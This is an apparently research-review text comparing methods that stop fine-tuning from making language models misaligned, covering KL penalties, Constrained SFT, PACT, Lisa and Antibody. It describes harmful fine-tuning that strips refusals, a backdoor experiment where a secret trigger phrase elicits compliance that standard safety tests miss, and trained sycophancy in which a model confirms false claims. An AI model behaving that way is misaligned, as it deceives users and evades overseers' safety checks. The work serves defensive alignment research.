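Azarbal and colleagues use "selective generalization" to mean training that teaches a model an intended skill without making it broadly misaligned. The trainer has the task data and a set of alignment examples. This set is less than a quarter of the size of the training data and does not cover every situation where the model might behave badly. A real developer would face the same limit, since nobody can list in advance all the ways a model might generalize.

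For the first task, they trained Qwen3-8B on subtly bad medical advice from the group that supplied Kaczér and colleagues' legal, medical and security datasets. The model was supposed to learn the bad medical advice but stay aligned on everything else. The alignment examples came from HHH, a dataset of "helpful, honest and harmless" answers, and only 221 were unique. GPT-4.1-nano scored the tuned models' answers from 0 to 100. The original model's answers never scored below 80, so they counted any lower score as misaligned.

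The second task produced sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others proposed one and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always correct, so the training data never showed the assistant disagreeing. The model improved at mathematics, including remainder problems that were not in the data, but it also began to confirm false claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine. To rule out ignorance, the researchers counted only claims on which the model gave the right answer when asked directly. The alignment examples for this task showed an assistant correcting wrong claims about capital cities.

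### How the methods compare

Most of the methods have a setting that controls how strongly they protect alignment. Azarbal and colleagues trained models at several settings and plotted each model as a point. On the medical task, the vertical axis shows the share of misaligned answers to medical questions, which counts as task performance, and the horizontal axis shows the share of aligned answers to general questions. Suppose one model scores 60% on the medical axis and 85% on the general one, and a second scores 40% and 95%, so neither is better on both. A third model at 55% and 80% is worse than the first on both, so there is no reason to choose it. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model beats on both axes.

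| Method | How it protects alignment | Result on medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Adds the alignment examples to the training data | General alignment slightly lower |
| Upweighted mixing | Gives those examples more weight in the loss | General alignment higher, task performance lower |
| KL penalty | Matches the reference model's output probabilities on the examples | Among the two best trade-offs |
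| DPO | Trains on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers | Among the two best trade-offs |
| Representation constraint | Penalizes changes in every layer's hidden states on the examples | Behind KL and DPO |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the alignment gradient | Behind KL and DPO |
| SafeLoRA | Projects the finished weight update and uses no examples | Worse than the other plotted methods |

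A seventh method, O-LoRA, keeps the updates for the task and the updates for the alignment data in perpendicular subspaces. It performed so badly that the plots omit it.

The results only partly support the claim in the post's summary that a simple KL penalty outperforms more sophisticated methods. DPO did about as well on medical advice, and gradient projection had the best trade-off on the sycophancy task, where the KL penalty and the representation constraint were only promising. The sycophancy ranking is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals were wide even with six training runs per method. Results on medical advice varied little between runs. Azarbal and colleagues also cite an independent finding, on the same medical data, that a KL penalty worked better than mixing. Longer training with the penalty improved the trade-off further.

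SafeLoRA performed poorly on both tasks. The researchers suggest it did poorly on sycophancy because it takes its safe direction from instruction tuning, which may itself have made the model more sycophantic.

### Why matching the reference model can teach more

A written answer gives the model one correct token at each position, while the reference model gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that the full set of probabilities is a denser signal because it shows how safe or unsafe each alternative is.

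This invented example looks at the first word of the answer to one alignment prompt. Learning bad advice raises the probability of a harmful opening from 0.001 to 0.10. The last column shows the model after some training on a written answer.

| | Reference model | After learning bad advice | After some training on the written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word of the written answer | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
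| Other harmless openings | 0.399 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Harmful opening | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Loss on the written answer | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

The loss on the written answer is now much lower than the reference model's, yet the harmful opening is still a hundred times as likely as it was originally. The KL divergence has doubled. More training on the written answer would eventually remove the harmful opening on this prompt, but the model could simply be memorizing the answer, without behaving better on other prompts. Azarbal and colleagues similarly describe the failure of mixing as overfitting to the alignment examples.

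The gradients show the same difference. Let $p_i$ be the tuned model's probability for token $i$, $q_i$ the reference model's, and $y$ the token in the written answer. The derivatives with respect to the logit of token $i$ are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{written}}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y], \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)}{\partial z_i} = p_i - q_i .$$

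Training on a written answer produces a gradient even when the model hasn't changed from the original, while the gradient of the KL penalty is zero when the two models agree. Replay and distillation differ in the same way. Azarbal and colleagues put the tuned model first in the divergence, which changes the formula, but the gradient is still zero when the models agree.

If the reference model writes the answers, the KL penalty and training on those answers have the same gradient on average. The KL penalty then mainly removes sampling noise, which matters most with few examples. A reader of the post raised this point and asked why the gap between KL and mixing was so large. One of the researchers replied that the reference model had not written the HHH answers, so mixing taught the model the dataset's particular patterns. HHH also consists of preference pairs, and some of its preferred answers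 are better than the rejected ones but still not well aligned.

A KL penalty takes its targets from the reference model, so faults in the written answers do less harm. DPO can also cope with a mediocre preferred answer, because it learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. Its success shows that a method can get more out of the same dataset without matching a full distribution, although DPO also used the rejected answers, which mixing alignment examples into the fine-tuning data did not.

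Yi and colleagues' results suggest that training on written safe answers can be enough when only a small share of the customer's data is harmful. They trained Gemma-3-4B on labelled film reviews mixed with openly harmful examples and gave each defence 100 safety examples. When 5% of the customer's data was harmful, simply mixing the safety examples into the training data left 3.1% of answers to harmful prompts unsafe, compared with 3.3% for SafeGrad. At 25%, the rates were 37.5% and 4.2%. SafeGrad combines a KL loss on the safety examples with gradient projection, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of its advantage comes from the KL loss.

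### Testing explanations for the two rankings

The disagreement is sharpest on medical advice, which both groups used.

| | Azarbal and colleagues | Kaczér and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Prompts under the KL penalty | Alignment examples | Harmful training examples |
| Added examples | About 300 from HHH | About 270 from WildGuardMix |
| Effect of simple mixing on general questions | Slightly less aligned | Misaligned answers fell from 19.8% to 4.4% |
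| Answer counts as misaligned if | Alignment score is below 80 | Alignment score is below 30 and coherence above 50 |
| Learning the bad medical advice counts as | Success | Success |

The results disagree in two ways, which may have different causes. Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty did worse at preserving the narrow behaviour, and their added examples did much better at preventing general misalignment.

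A good explanation for the weaker KL result is that a penalty on separate alignment examples constrains the medical answers only through shared weights. Kaczér and colleagues did not test this directly, but they came close by interleaving answers from the original model with the task data. When these answers amounted to 50% of the task data, 0.6% of the model's general answers and 53.3% of its medical answers were misaligned. With a KL penalty on the harmful examples, the figures were 1.6% and 35.8%. Holding the model close to its original behaviour on general prompts therefore did not stop it from learning the narrow task.

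The evidence is indirect because interleaving also made 14.5% of the general answers incoherent, compared with 0.5% under the KL penalty. This explanation also cannot account for the second disagreement, since simple mixing uses no KL penalty.

Both studies added roughly the same number of examples, so that number does not explain why mixing failed in one and worked in the other. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiment, adding even 1%, or 54 examples, reduced general misalignment after medical training from 19.8% to 12.7%. A 50% share reduced it to 0.5% and left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged. Azarbal and colleagues' upweighting, by contrast, reduced task performance, possibly because a larger weight makes the model fit the same 221 examples more closely, while a larger share adds new ones.

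**Selection by loss gap** explains only part of the difference. It put interleaving just ahead of the KL penalty after medical training, but interleaving randomly chosen examples already achieved most of the reduction.

**The content of the examples** is a more likely cause. Mixing alignment examples into the training data preserved alignment better when Azarbal and colleagues replaced HHH with a more varied safety dataset from Levy and colleagues (2022). The two datasets differ in variety, subject matter and quality, so this result does not show which difference mattered.

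Who wrote the answers seems to matter less, at least when the answers are good. With 5% added data, general misalignment across Kaczér and colleagues' four datasets averaged 2.4% when the original model had written the interleaved answers and 2.2% when the answers came from WildGuardMix. The original model's answers produced less incoherence, at 12.9% compared with 18.5%. The reply about HHH may therefore hold for that dataset but not for mixing in general.

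How closely the alignment examples resemble the tested behaviour also matters. On the sycophancy task, only alignment examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic. WildGuardMix contains harmless requests on a wide range of subjects, so it may resemble the general test questions more than HHH does.

Azarbal and colleagues tested this by teaching a Gemma model to name a colour for each combination of a point and a trigger word, then retraining it with different colours for words describing positive emotions. Accuracy on all other kinds of words fell to zero. Adding 20 examples with one word from another category restored the correct colours for that word but usually for few others. With five words, the benefit began to spread to categories not in the added data. Words for negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the retrained words, were the hardest to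 protect, and random strings of characters were the easiest. Alignment examples thus seem to help most when they resemble the behaviour being tested, and behaviours seem hardest to protect when they resemble the fine-tuning task. The experiment only mixed the added examples into the training data, so it does not show whether the benefit would spread further if the same examples were used for a KL penalty.

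Both groups wanted the model to learn the narrow behaviour, so a difference in that goal cannot explain the conflict. But a KL penalty on alignment examples would be the weaker choice for a provider that wants to suppress the bad advice itself, because it leaves much of the narrow behaviour in place.

Differences in scoring could also contribute to the studies' different results. A muddled answer might score below 80 for alignment and count as misaligned in one study, while the other would exclude it as incoherent. Interleaving produced many incoherent answers in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, so the alignment threshold of 80 could make mixing look worse.

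### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A single experiment could train one model on the bad medical advice with three sets of 270 distinct alignment examples: HHH, a random sample of WildGuardMix, and a sample selected by loss gap. For each set, separate conditions would train on the original written answers, train on answers sampled from the reference model, and apply a KL penalty on the prompts. A tenth condition would apply the KL penalty to the medical training examples. Each condition needs several weights to show its full trade-off, and the researchers would score every answer under both definitions of misalignment.

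If computing the KL penalty on alignment examples instead of medical ones preserves more of the narrow behaviour at equal general alignment, the choice of prompts explains the penalty's weaker result. If mixing in HHH examples works once the reference model writes the answers, the original answers caused the earlier failure. If it still fails while WildGuardMix succeeds, the HHH prompts cover too little. Any remaining gap between training on sampled answers and applying the KL penalty on the same prompts would measure the benefit of matching the whole distribution, along with any effect of the order of the two models in the divergence.

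Running the ten conditions with five weights and three random seeds takes 150 training runs. Kaczér and colleagues estimate 80 GPU-hours per hundred runs, so the training would take about 120 GPU-hours. Computing the reference model's outputs and running the evaluation would add to that.

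## Openly harmful training examples: fixed, adaptive and token-weighted KL penalties

Kaczér et al. and Azarbal et al. counted it as a success when a model learned the bad advice in its training data. But when a customer uploads compliant answers to dangerous requests, the provider wants the model to learn the customer's task and nothing from the harmful examples. A strong KL penalty on those examples would block the unwanted learning, but the provider does not know which examples they are because its filter has already missed them. Applying the same penalty to every example would also keep the model from learning the task.

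Constrained SFT therefore concentrates the restraint on the first tokens of a response, adaptive KL regularization on risky examples, and a method called PACT on the words that typically make up a refusal. All three methods assume that the provider runs the training.

### Constrained SFT and the opening of a response

Fine-tuning can undo a refusal by changing only the first few words of a response, because each token a language model writes depends on those before it. A response usually complies if it opens with agreement and refuses if it opens with "I cannot". Suppose a safe model gives an agreeable opening a probability of 0.001 but would readily continue it with harmful content. If fine-tuning raises that probability to 0.9, the whole harmful answer becomes 900 times as likely, even if the probabilities of the later tokens stay the same.

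Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed Constrained SFT in 2025, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, to protect those words. Goel and colleagues, who use it as their main baseline, give a loss that for the token at position $t$ amounts to

$$\ell_t = -\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma(\beta_t\,\rho_t), \qquad \rho_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

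Here $\rho_t$ is the amount by which training has raised the token's log-probability, and $\beta_t$ is large for early positions and small for later ones. The gradient is the ordinary supervised gradient multiplied by $2\sigma(-\beta_t\rho_t)$. This factor equals 1 before training and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. Once a token is ten times as likely as it was before training, the factor is 0.02 for $\beta_t = 2$ and 0.89 for $\beta_t = 0.1$. Later tokens therefore train almost normally, while the probabilities of early tokens soon stop changing much.

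The constraint does not distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones. If a customer's task requires responses to open in a new way, such as with a fixed format, the constraint resists that change as much as it resists a harmful answer.

### A KL coefficient that follows the risk

Goel and colleagues vary the strength of the penalty with the estimated danger of the training data. A safety critic produces a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is

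$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}, \qquad \beta = 0.1 + 0.8\,s.$$

The ratio $\beta/(1-\beta)$ corresponds to the coefficient in an ordinary KL penalty. It rises from 0.11 for data that the critic scores as safe to 9 for data it scores as certainly harmful.

Goel and colleagues built two critics. The activation-based critic is a logistic regression on the reference model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt. The most informative layer differs between models, so the critic pools scores from several layers. They trained it on harmless instructions and on harmful prompts from PROBE-Bench, a dataset they built. The critic's AUROC exceeded 0.9, so a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 90% of the time.

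The second critic uses OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b as a judge. It rates generated responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the software rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. The judge made training 17.5% slower, while the activation-based critic added almost no time. Both versions can store the reference model's outputs in advance so that it doesn't have to run during training. However, with a vocabulary of 32,000, the outputs for 300 examples of 2,048 tokens take about 74 GB, so those for 5,000 examples would take about 1.2 TB.

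The activation-based critic scores each training example from the prompt alone, without the answer. That suits openly harmful data, where the prompt reveals the danger. But if the request is innocent and the answer contains insecure code or bad medical advice, the critic would probably give the example a low score and leave the penalty near its minimum.

In a test relevant to this concern, Goel and colleagues trained models on 100 examples of the "absolutely obedient agent" persona, in which the requests themselves can be harmless. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate (ASR) was 2.0% before training, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, 10.5% with Constrained SFT and 8.8% with the adaptive penalty. On Qwen2.5-7B, the adaptive penalty reduced ASR only from 22.8% to 16.0%.

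### Training on harmful examples alone

In the main experiment, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models for 20 epochs (passes over the data) on 300 harmful examples from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of dangerous requests. They then measured ASR on the same benchmark.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained SFT | Adaptive KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 97.3% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
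| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 96.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 96.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 96.9% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 96.9% | 14.0% | 9.1% |

HEx-PHI has only 300 prompts, so the test prompts appear to be the ones the models trained on. If so, the results show whether a penalty keeps a model from learning particular answers. The data contain no useful task, so the results don't measure how much a penalty would interfere with learning a customer's task, and a model that learned nothing would get the best possible score.

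With fixed weights of 0.1 on the task loss and 0.9 on the KL term, ASR was 9.3% on Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% on Llama-3.2-3B, almost the same as with the adaptive penalty. This is expected, since a good critic should hold the coefficient at its upper bound when every prompt is harmful. For the same reason, it means little that the two critics' results differed by only about 0.3 points. With the fixed weights reversed, to 0.9 on the task loss and 0.1 on the KL term, ASR stayed above 89%.

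Even the strong penalty may leave more of the harmful behaviour in place than these figures suggest. In the paper's account of how the code computes the divergence, the reference model comes first. Let $q_i$ be the reference model's probability for token $i$ and $y$ the token in the training answer. If the model can fit each position exactly, the loss is lowest at

$$p_i = \beta\,q_i + (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[i=y].$$

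With $\beta = 0.9$, a harmful opening whose probability started at 0.001 ends near 0.10. (If the tuned model comes first in the KL term, as in the paper's main formula, it would end near 0.03.) The only sampling temperature that Goel and colleagues list is 0.1, at which a token with a probability of 10% is almost never chosen over one with 90%. At a temperature of 1, the harmful opening would begin about one response in ten. Testing the models at higher temperatures would show whether this danger is real.

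The protection did extend to other benchmarks. This table gives the share of harmful answers after the same harmful training, averaged over the five models:

| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained SFT | Adaptive KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 82.6% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| HarmBench | 85.3% | 10.9% | 9.5% |
| SORRY-Bench | 74.5% | 14.3% | 10.5% |
| BeaverTails | 40.9% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| PROBE-Bench | 31.4% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

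The adaptive penalty had the lower rate in 23 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark, though its average rate on HarmBench was only 1.4 points lower. The critic's training prompts also came from PROBE-Bench, so that benchmark is not an independent test. The HEx-PHI rates here don't match the earlier ones. Phi-3.5-mini with the adaptive penalty, for example, scores 13.3% on this measure and 1.7% on the earlier one, so rates can be compared reliably only within a table.

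A harder case is harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger phrase. Goel and colleagues trained models on examples that paired ordinary harmful prompts with refusals and prompts containing the trigger with compliant answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, four of the five models complied with 90% to 95% of triggered prompts but fewer than 5% of untriggered ones, so a standard safety test would have missed the problem. Those four models complied with 21% to 46% of triggered prompts when trained with Constrained SFT, and 4% to 18% with the adaptive penalty.

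### Harmful examples mixed into ordinary data

Adaptation should pay off when most of the data are harmless, because the penalty can relax on them. Goel and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the Alpaca instructions at five shares from 1% to 9%. Averaged over all shares and models, the results were:

| Training | ASR on HEx-PHI | Win rate on Alpaca instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.2% | 71.3% |
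| Constrained SFT | 7.4% | 68.2% |
| Adaptive KL | 3.9% | 69.3% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, ASR was 82.4% when 1% of the examples were harmful and 83.1% when 9% were, so a provider cannot assume that a small share of harmful examples is safe.

The adaptive penalty's reported lead over Constrained SFT needs checking. For Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the reported ASRs of the two methods differ by exactly 4.00 points in 14 of 15 comparisons. On 300 prompts, that is 12 answers each time, and the gap would normally vary more between separate training runs. On the other two models, it ranged from 0.3 to 5.7 points. The runs are good evidence that both methods protect a model, but weaker evidence for the size of the difference between them.

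They also omit the most direct test of adaptation, a comparison with a fixed KL weight of 0.9 on the same mixtures. If the fixed weight reduced the win rate much more than the adaptive one, adaptation would be justified.

The paper describes the critic's score sometimes as applying to an example and sometimes to a batch, and this difference also matters. If one of eight examples in a batch is harmful and the code averages their scores, $s$ is about 0.125 and $\beta$ is only 0.2, so the harmful example would train at 80% of full weight. The low ASRs suggest that the code scores examples separately or otherwise lets a single risky example dominate the batch's score.

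The adaptive penalty works less well when the training data is entirely harmless, because its critic detects harmful prompts and there are none in the data. After training on GSM8K mathematics problems, Phi-3.5-mini's ASR on HEx-PHI was 29.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 19.0% with the adaptive penalty, compared with 1.4% before training. This damage comes from side effects of learning mathematics. With the adaptive penalty, Qwen2.5-7B's ASR rose from 4.1% to 11.7%, while the two Llama models did better, ending at 2.7% and 1.0%.

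Those runs are a poor guide to how much the methods reduce task performance, because any method that restrains training will look useful when the training itself lowers accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered GSM8K accuracy on four of the five models. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 74.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 79.3% with constrained SFT and 78.5% with the adaptive penalty.

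### PACT and the words of a refusal

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* proposes PACT, a method that applies its KL term to 50 "safety tokens". To find them, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful prompts safely, then selected the tokens whose probability it raised most, on average, compared with the pretrained model it came from. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also "or" and the comma.

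Adding 5 to the logits of the safety tokens in the pretrained model lowered its attack success rate (ASR) on JailbreakBench from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas doing the same to random tokens gave an ASR of 35.0%. Blocking the safety tokens raised ASR only to 41.5%, so the model could still refuse in other ways. These results fit the claim that the safety tokens are sufficient to produce refusals but not necessary, which is weaker than the researchers' conclusion that safety depends on a limited set of tokens. They did not check whether the boost also caused the model to refuse harmless prompts.

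Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, PACT also multiplies the reference model's probabilities for the safety tokens by weights that reflect their importance, then rescales them to sum to 1. It leaves the tuned model's probabilities unweighted. If the reference model divides its probability equally between two safety tokens with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the target becomes 0.75 and 0.25, so the penalty pushes even an unchanged model towards the first token. PACT can therefore make a model safer than its reference, which an ordinary KL penalty cannot. It could also increase over-refusal, which the experiments don't measure.

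The other change addresses a problem with harmful training answers. At each position, both models read the answer so far. If it is already harmful, the reference model also expects it to continue that way, and matching the reference there offers little protection. PACT therefore mixes in a second set of reference predictions, computed from the answer so far without the user's prompt. The weight on this second set is

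$$c_t = \sigma\big(I_{\text{tuned}}(t) - I_{\text{no prompt}}(t)\big),$$

where $I$ is the fraction of the safety tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability within the set. A larger $I$ means that the model is less sure how to refuse. Since $I$ lies between 0 and 1, $c_t$ stays between 0.27 and 0.73. It applies in full to the first positions of the answer and then fades.

The main experiment trained for three epochs on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them unsafe and the rest from SST-2 film reviews, AG News (the topic of news articles) or GSM8K. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

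| Task | Training | Task accuracy | StrongREJECT ASR | HarmBench ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Before fine-tuning | 87.2% | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.9% | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| | Constrained SFT | 92.3% | 15.9% | 45.5% |
| | PACT | 92.8% | 6.4% | 20.5% |
| AG News | Before fine-tuning | 83.2% | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.9% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
| | Constrained SFT | 89.3% | 16.9% | 45.5% |
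| | PACT | 89.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K | Before fine-tuning | 56.6% | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.7% | 71.3% | 94.5% |
| | Constrained SFT | 56.0% | 10.9% | 80.0% |
| | PACT | 80.9% | 9.3% | 29.5% |

PACT was safer than Constrained SFT on every task and kept most of the gain in accuracy. But the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench stayed above the original 7.0% for every version of this model trained with PACT, and the GSM8K version answered nearly three in ten of the benchmark's requests. PACT worked better on other models trained on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B had a HarmBench ASR of 0.0% with PACT, compared with 87.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 9.5% for the original model. Gemma-2-9B had an ASR of 14.5% with PACT, compared with 86.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

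The researchers added PACT's parts one at a time on AG News, starting from a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary:

| Penalty | Task accuracy | HarmBench ASR |
|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Safety tokens only | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| With importance weights | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| With predictions that omit the prompt | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| With fading over later positions (PACT) | 89.1% | 13.5% |

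Restricting the penalty to a few tokens accounts for only 4 points of the improvement, compared with 41 for the extra reference predictions. The restriction also did not improve task accuracy, which was highest when the penalty covered the whole vocabulary. No run combined a whole-vocabulary penalty with the extra predictions, so the choice of reference may matter much more than the choice of tokens.

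### Lisa: alternating between safety data and customer data

Replay has a weakness in this setting because the safety examples and the harmful ones push the same behaviour in opposite directions. Lisa (Huang et al., 2024) alternates between some steps of training on safety data and some on the customer's data. In each phase, it penalizes the distance between the current weights and the weights at the last switch, to limit how far one phase can undo the other. Like SafeAnchor's reference model, these anchor weights change during training, so small steps in a harmful direction can add up if the safety phases do not fully reverse them.

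In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) used Lisa as a baseline. They aligned Llama-2-7B themselves, then fine-tuned it on small datasets in which 20% of the examples were harmful. Training lasted 20 epochs, or 100 for AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. To compute the harmful score, they gave the model 699 malicious prompts and measured the share of its answers that a moderation model flagged.

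| Task | Harmful score: ordinary | Lisa | Antibody | Task score: ordinary | Lisa | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 36.3% | 22.9% | 1.5% | 92.7% | 92.5% | 93.6% |
| AG News | 34.6% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 85.4% | 84.5% | 87.3% |
| GSM8K | 23.9% | 5.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 9.2% | 15.1% |
| AlpacaEval | 39.5% | 11.4% | 24.2% | 61.4% | 57.6% | 58.1% |

Lisa reduced harm on every task, but more than a fifth of the answers on SST-2 and AG News were still harmful. It also lowered task performance by 0.2 to 3.8 points.

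Antibody gives each training example a weight based on what the model already knows about refusing. For an example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and a stock refusal $y_r$, it computes

$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}$$

and turns the scores in a batch into weights with a softmax. A safe model finds the refusal more likely than a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores. If 15 harmless examples in a batch score 2 and one harmful example scores −3, the harmful one gets a weight of about 0.05%, compared with 6.25% under equal weighting.

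This works only while the model still prefers to refuse. Antibody therefore changes the alignment stage as well. It trains the model so that a small step towards harmful answers lowers the loss on those answers very little, and so that the model still refuses after such a step. These changes give Antibody an advantage over Lisa, which began from ordinary alignment. With the weighting and only the first of these alignment changes, Antibody's harmful score on GSM8K was 4.4%, not far below Lisa's 5.9%. A provider can use the full method only if it also controls the alignment stage.

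Nguyen and colleagues also varied the share of harmful examples among 1,000 GSM8K examples:

| Harmful share | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.1% | 10.7% | 15.6% | 19.1% | 23.9% | 27.9% |
| Lisa | 1.0% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| Antibody | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Harm rises steadily with the share of harmful examples in Nguyen and colleagues' study, but jumps at the smallest share tested in the other two. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on AG News gave a HarmBench attack success rate of 8.0% with clean data, 93.0% with 5% unsafe data and 95.0% with 10%. With PACT, the rates were 6.0%, 9.0% and 13.5%. Part of the difference between studies may come from the number of harmful examples, since a 5% share meant 50 examples for Nguyen and colleagues and 250 in the AG News run.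 Nguyen and colleagues also found that larger datasets made models less safe when the harmful share was fixed at 20%. Their lower learning rate, a third of the one used for PACT and a tenth of Goel and colleagues', may also have contributed.

Lisa did far worse when the customer's data were entirely harmful. In Goel and colleagues' HEx-PHI experiment, its ASR was 63% to 69% across the five models, compared with 2% to 9% for the adaptive KL penalty. This is the most direct comparison of replay with a KL penalty on openly harmful data. But the test favors a penalty that simply stops the model from learning, and Lisa's result depends on how the experimenters set its anchor and divided the steps between phases. None of these studies compares Lisa with a KL penalty on mixed data, where Lisa did better.

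### Whether the loss weights transfer between tasks

Someone has to choose the strength of each penalty, and a value that works for one customer may fail for the next. Constrained SFT gives the clearest evidence of this. In the *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* experiments, it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy only slightly on AG News but erased the whole gain on GSM8K. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K accuracy was higher with constrained SFT than with ordinary fine-tuning.

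The answer format may explain the failure on Qwen. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 56.6% of GSM8K problems in this study but 89.2% in Goel and colleagues' study, so much of the gain from training probably came from learning how to present answers. A constraint on the first tokens could well hinder that learning.

The safety results of Constrained SFT also transfer poorly between studies. After harmful fine-tuning with this method, Llama-3.1-8B answered 5.0% of HarmBench requests harmfully in Goel and colleagues' study and 78.5% in the PACT study, so a provider could not have predicted one result from the other. The loss weights may not have caused the difference, because the studies used different harmful data, judges and learning rates.

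Adaptive KL regularization replaces the choice of one coefficient with the choice of two bounds, which Goel and colleagues picked after a search on the same HEx-PHI data they used for their main test. PACT's coefficient of 3 worked across three tasks and four models, which is better evidence that the setting transfers. But it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on SST-2 and 0.8 on GSM8K, and values above 5 began to interfere with learning the task. Constrained reinforcement learning would adjust its own weight according to measured harm, but none of the three studies includes it.

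### Whether protection fades with more epochs

Judging by the loss functions, the answer probably depends on the method. Constrained SFT slows learning from a harmful opening but never stops it, because the factor $2\sigma(-\beta_t\rho_t)$ never reaches zero. In a simplified model where each update raises a token's log-probability in proportion to that factor, ten times as much training adds about $\ln(10)/\beta_t$ to the log-probability. With $\beta_t = 2$, the token becomes roughly three times as likely. The pull of a fixed KL penalty over the whole vocabulary grows with the divergence until it balances the task loss, so the probability of a harmful opening should level off, as in the calculation for $\beta = 0.9$.

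This reasoning applies only to the prompts in the training data. Behaviour on other prompts can keep changing as the shared weights change, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw misalignment return during long training with their penalty still applied.

There is little direct evidence on how well these defences last as training continues. Goel and colleagues' penalty stayed effective for 20 epochs. With PACT, the average logits of the safety tokens at the start of an answer declined gradually over five epochs, though much less than under ordinary fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues varied training from 10 to 100 epochs, but only for Antibody and for Booster, a defence that acts only during alignment. Booster's harmful score rose considerably, while Antibody's stayed below 10%.

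Lisa had the lowest harmful score in the study's longest runs, which were 100 epochs on AlpacaEval. This may mean that repeated safety phases help in long training. However, the result comes from a single training run per method, and the task changed along with the number of epochs. Measuring ASR after every epoch for Constrained SFT, a fixed KL penalty and Lisa on the same mixed data would show whether they do. If the simplified account is right, ASR should keep rising slowly under Constrained SFT and level off under the KL penalty.

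## How benchmarks, judges and refusal measures change the ranking

Two studies of Constrained SFT reported very different attack success rates (ASR) for the same model on HarmBench, which may be partly because they used different judges. The choice of prompts can also reverse a conclusion within a single study. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts from several benchmarks. After training on GSM8K mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers much less often than it originally did on SORRY-Bench but more often on 500 clearly harmful prompts from BeaverTails, even though the same judge scored both sets.

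### What each benchmark measures

The benchmarks test for four failures: answering direct harmful requests, giving in to jailbreaks, refusing harmless requests, and misconduct in answers to open-ended questions. In *Objective Matters*, for example, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrapped harmful requests in jailbreak templates, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado presented them directly. The table lists the main combinations of prompts and judge.

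| Prompts | Failure tested | Study | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, 240 requests | Answering direct requests | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | HarmBench classifier |
| AdvBench | Answering direct requests | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | HarmBench classifier |
| HEx-PHI, 300 requests | Answering direct requests | Goel and colleagues | Two harm scores that disagree |
| BeaverTails, 1,000 prompts | Answering direct requests | Cho and colleagues | HarmBench classifier and a DeBERTa harm score |
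| SORRY-Bench, 440 requests | Answering direct requests | Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 and a compliance classifier |
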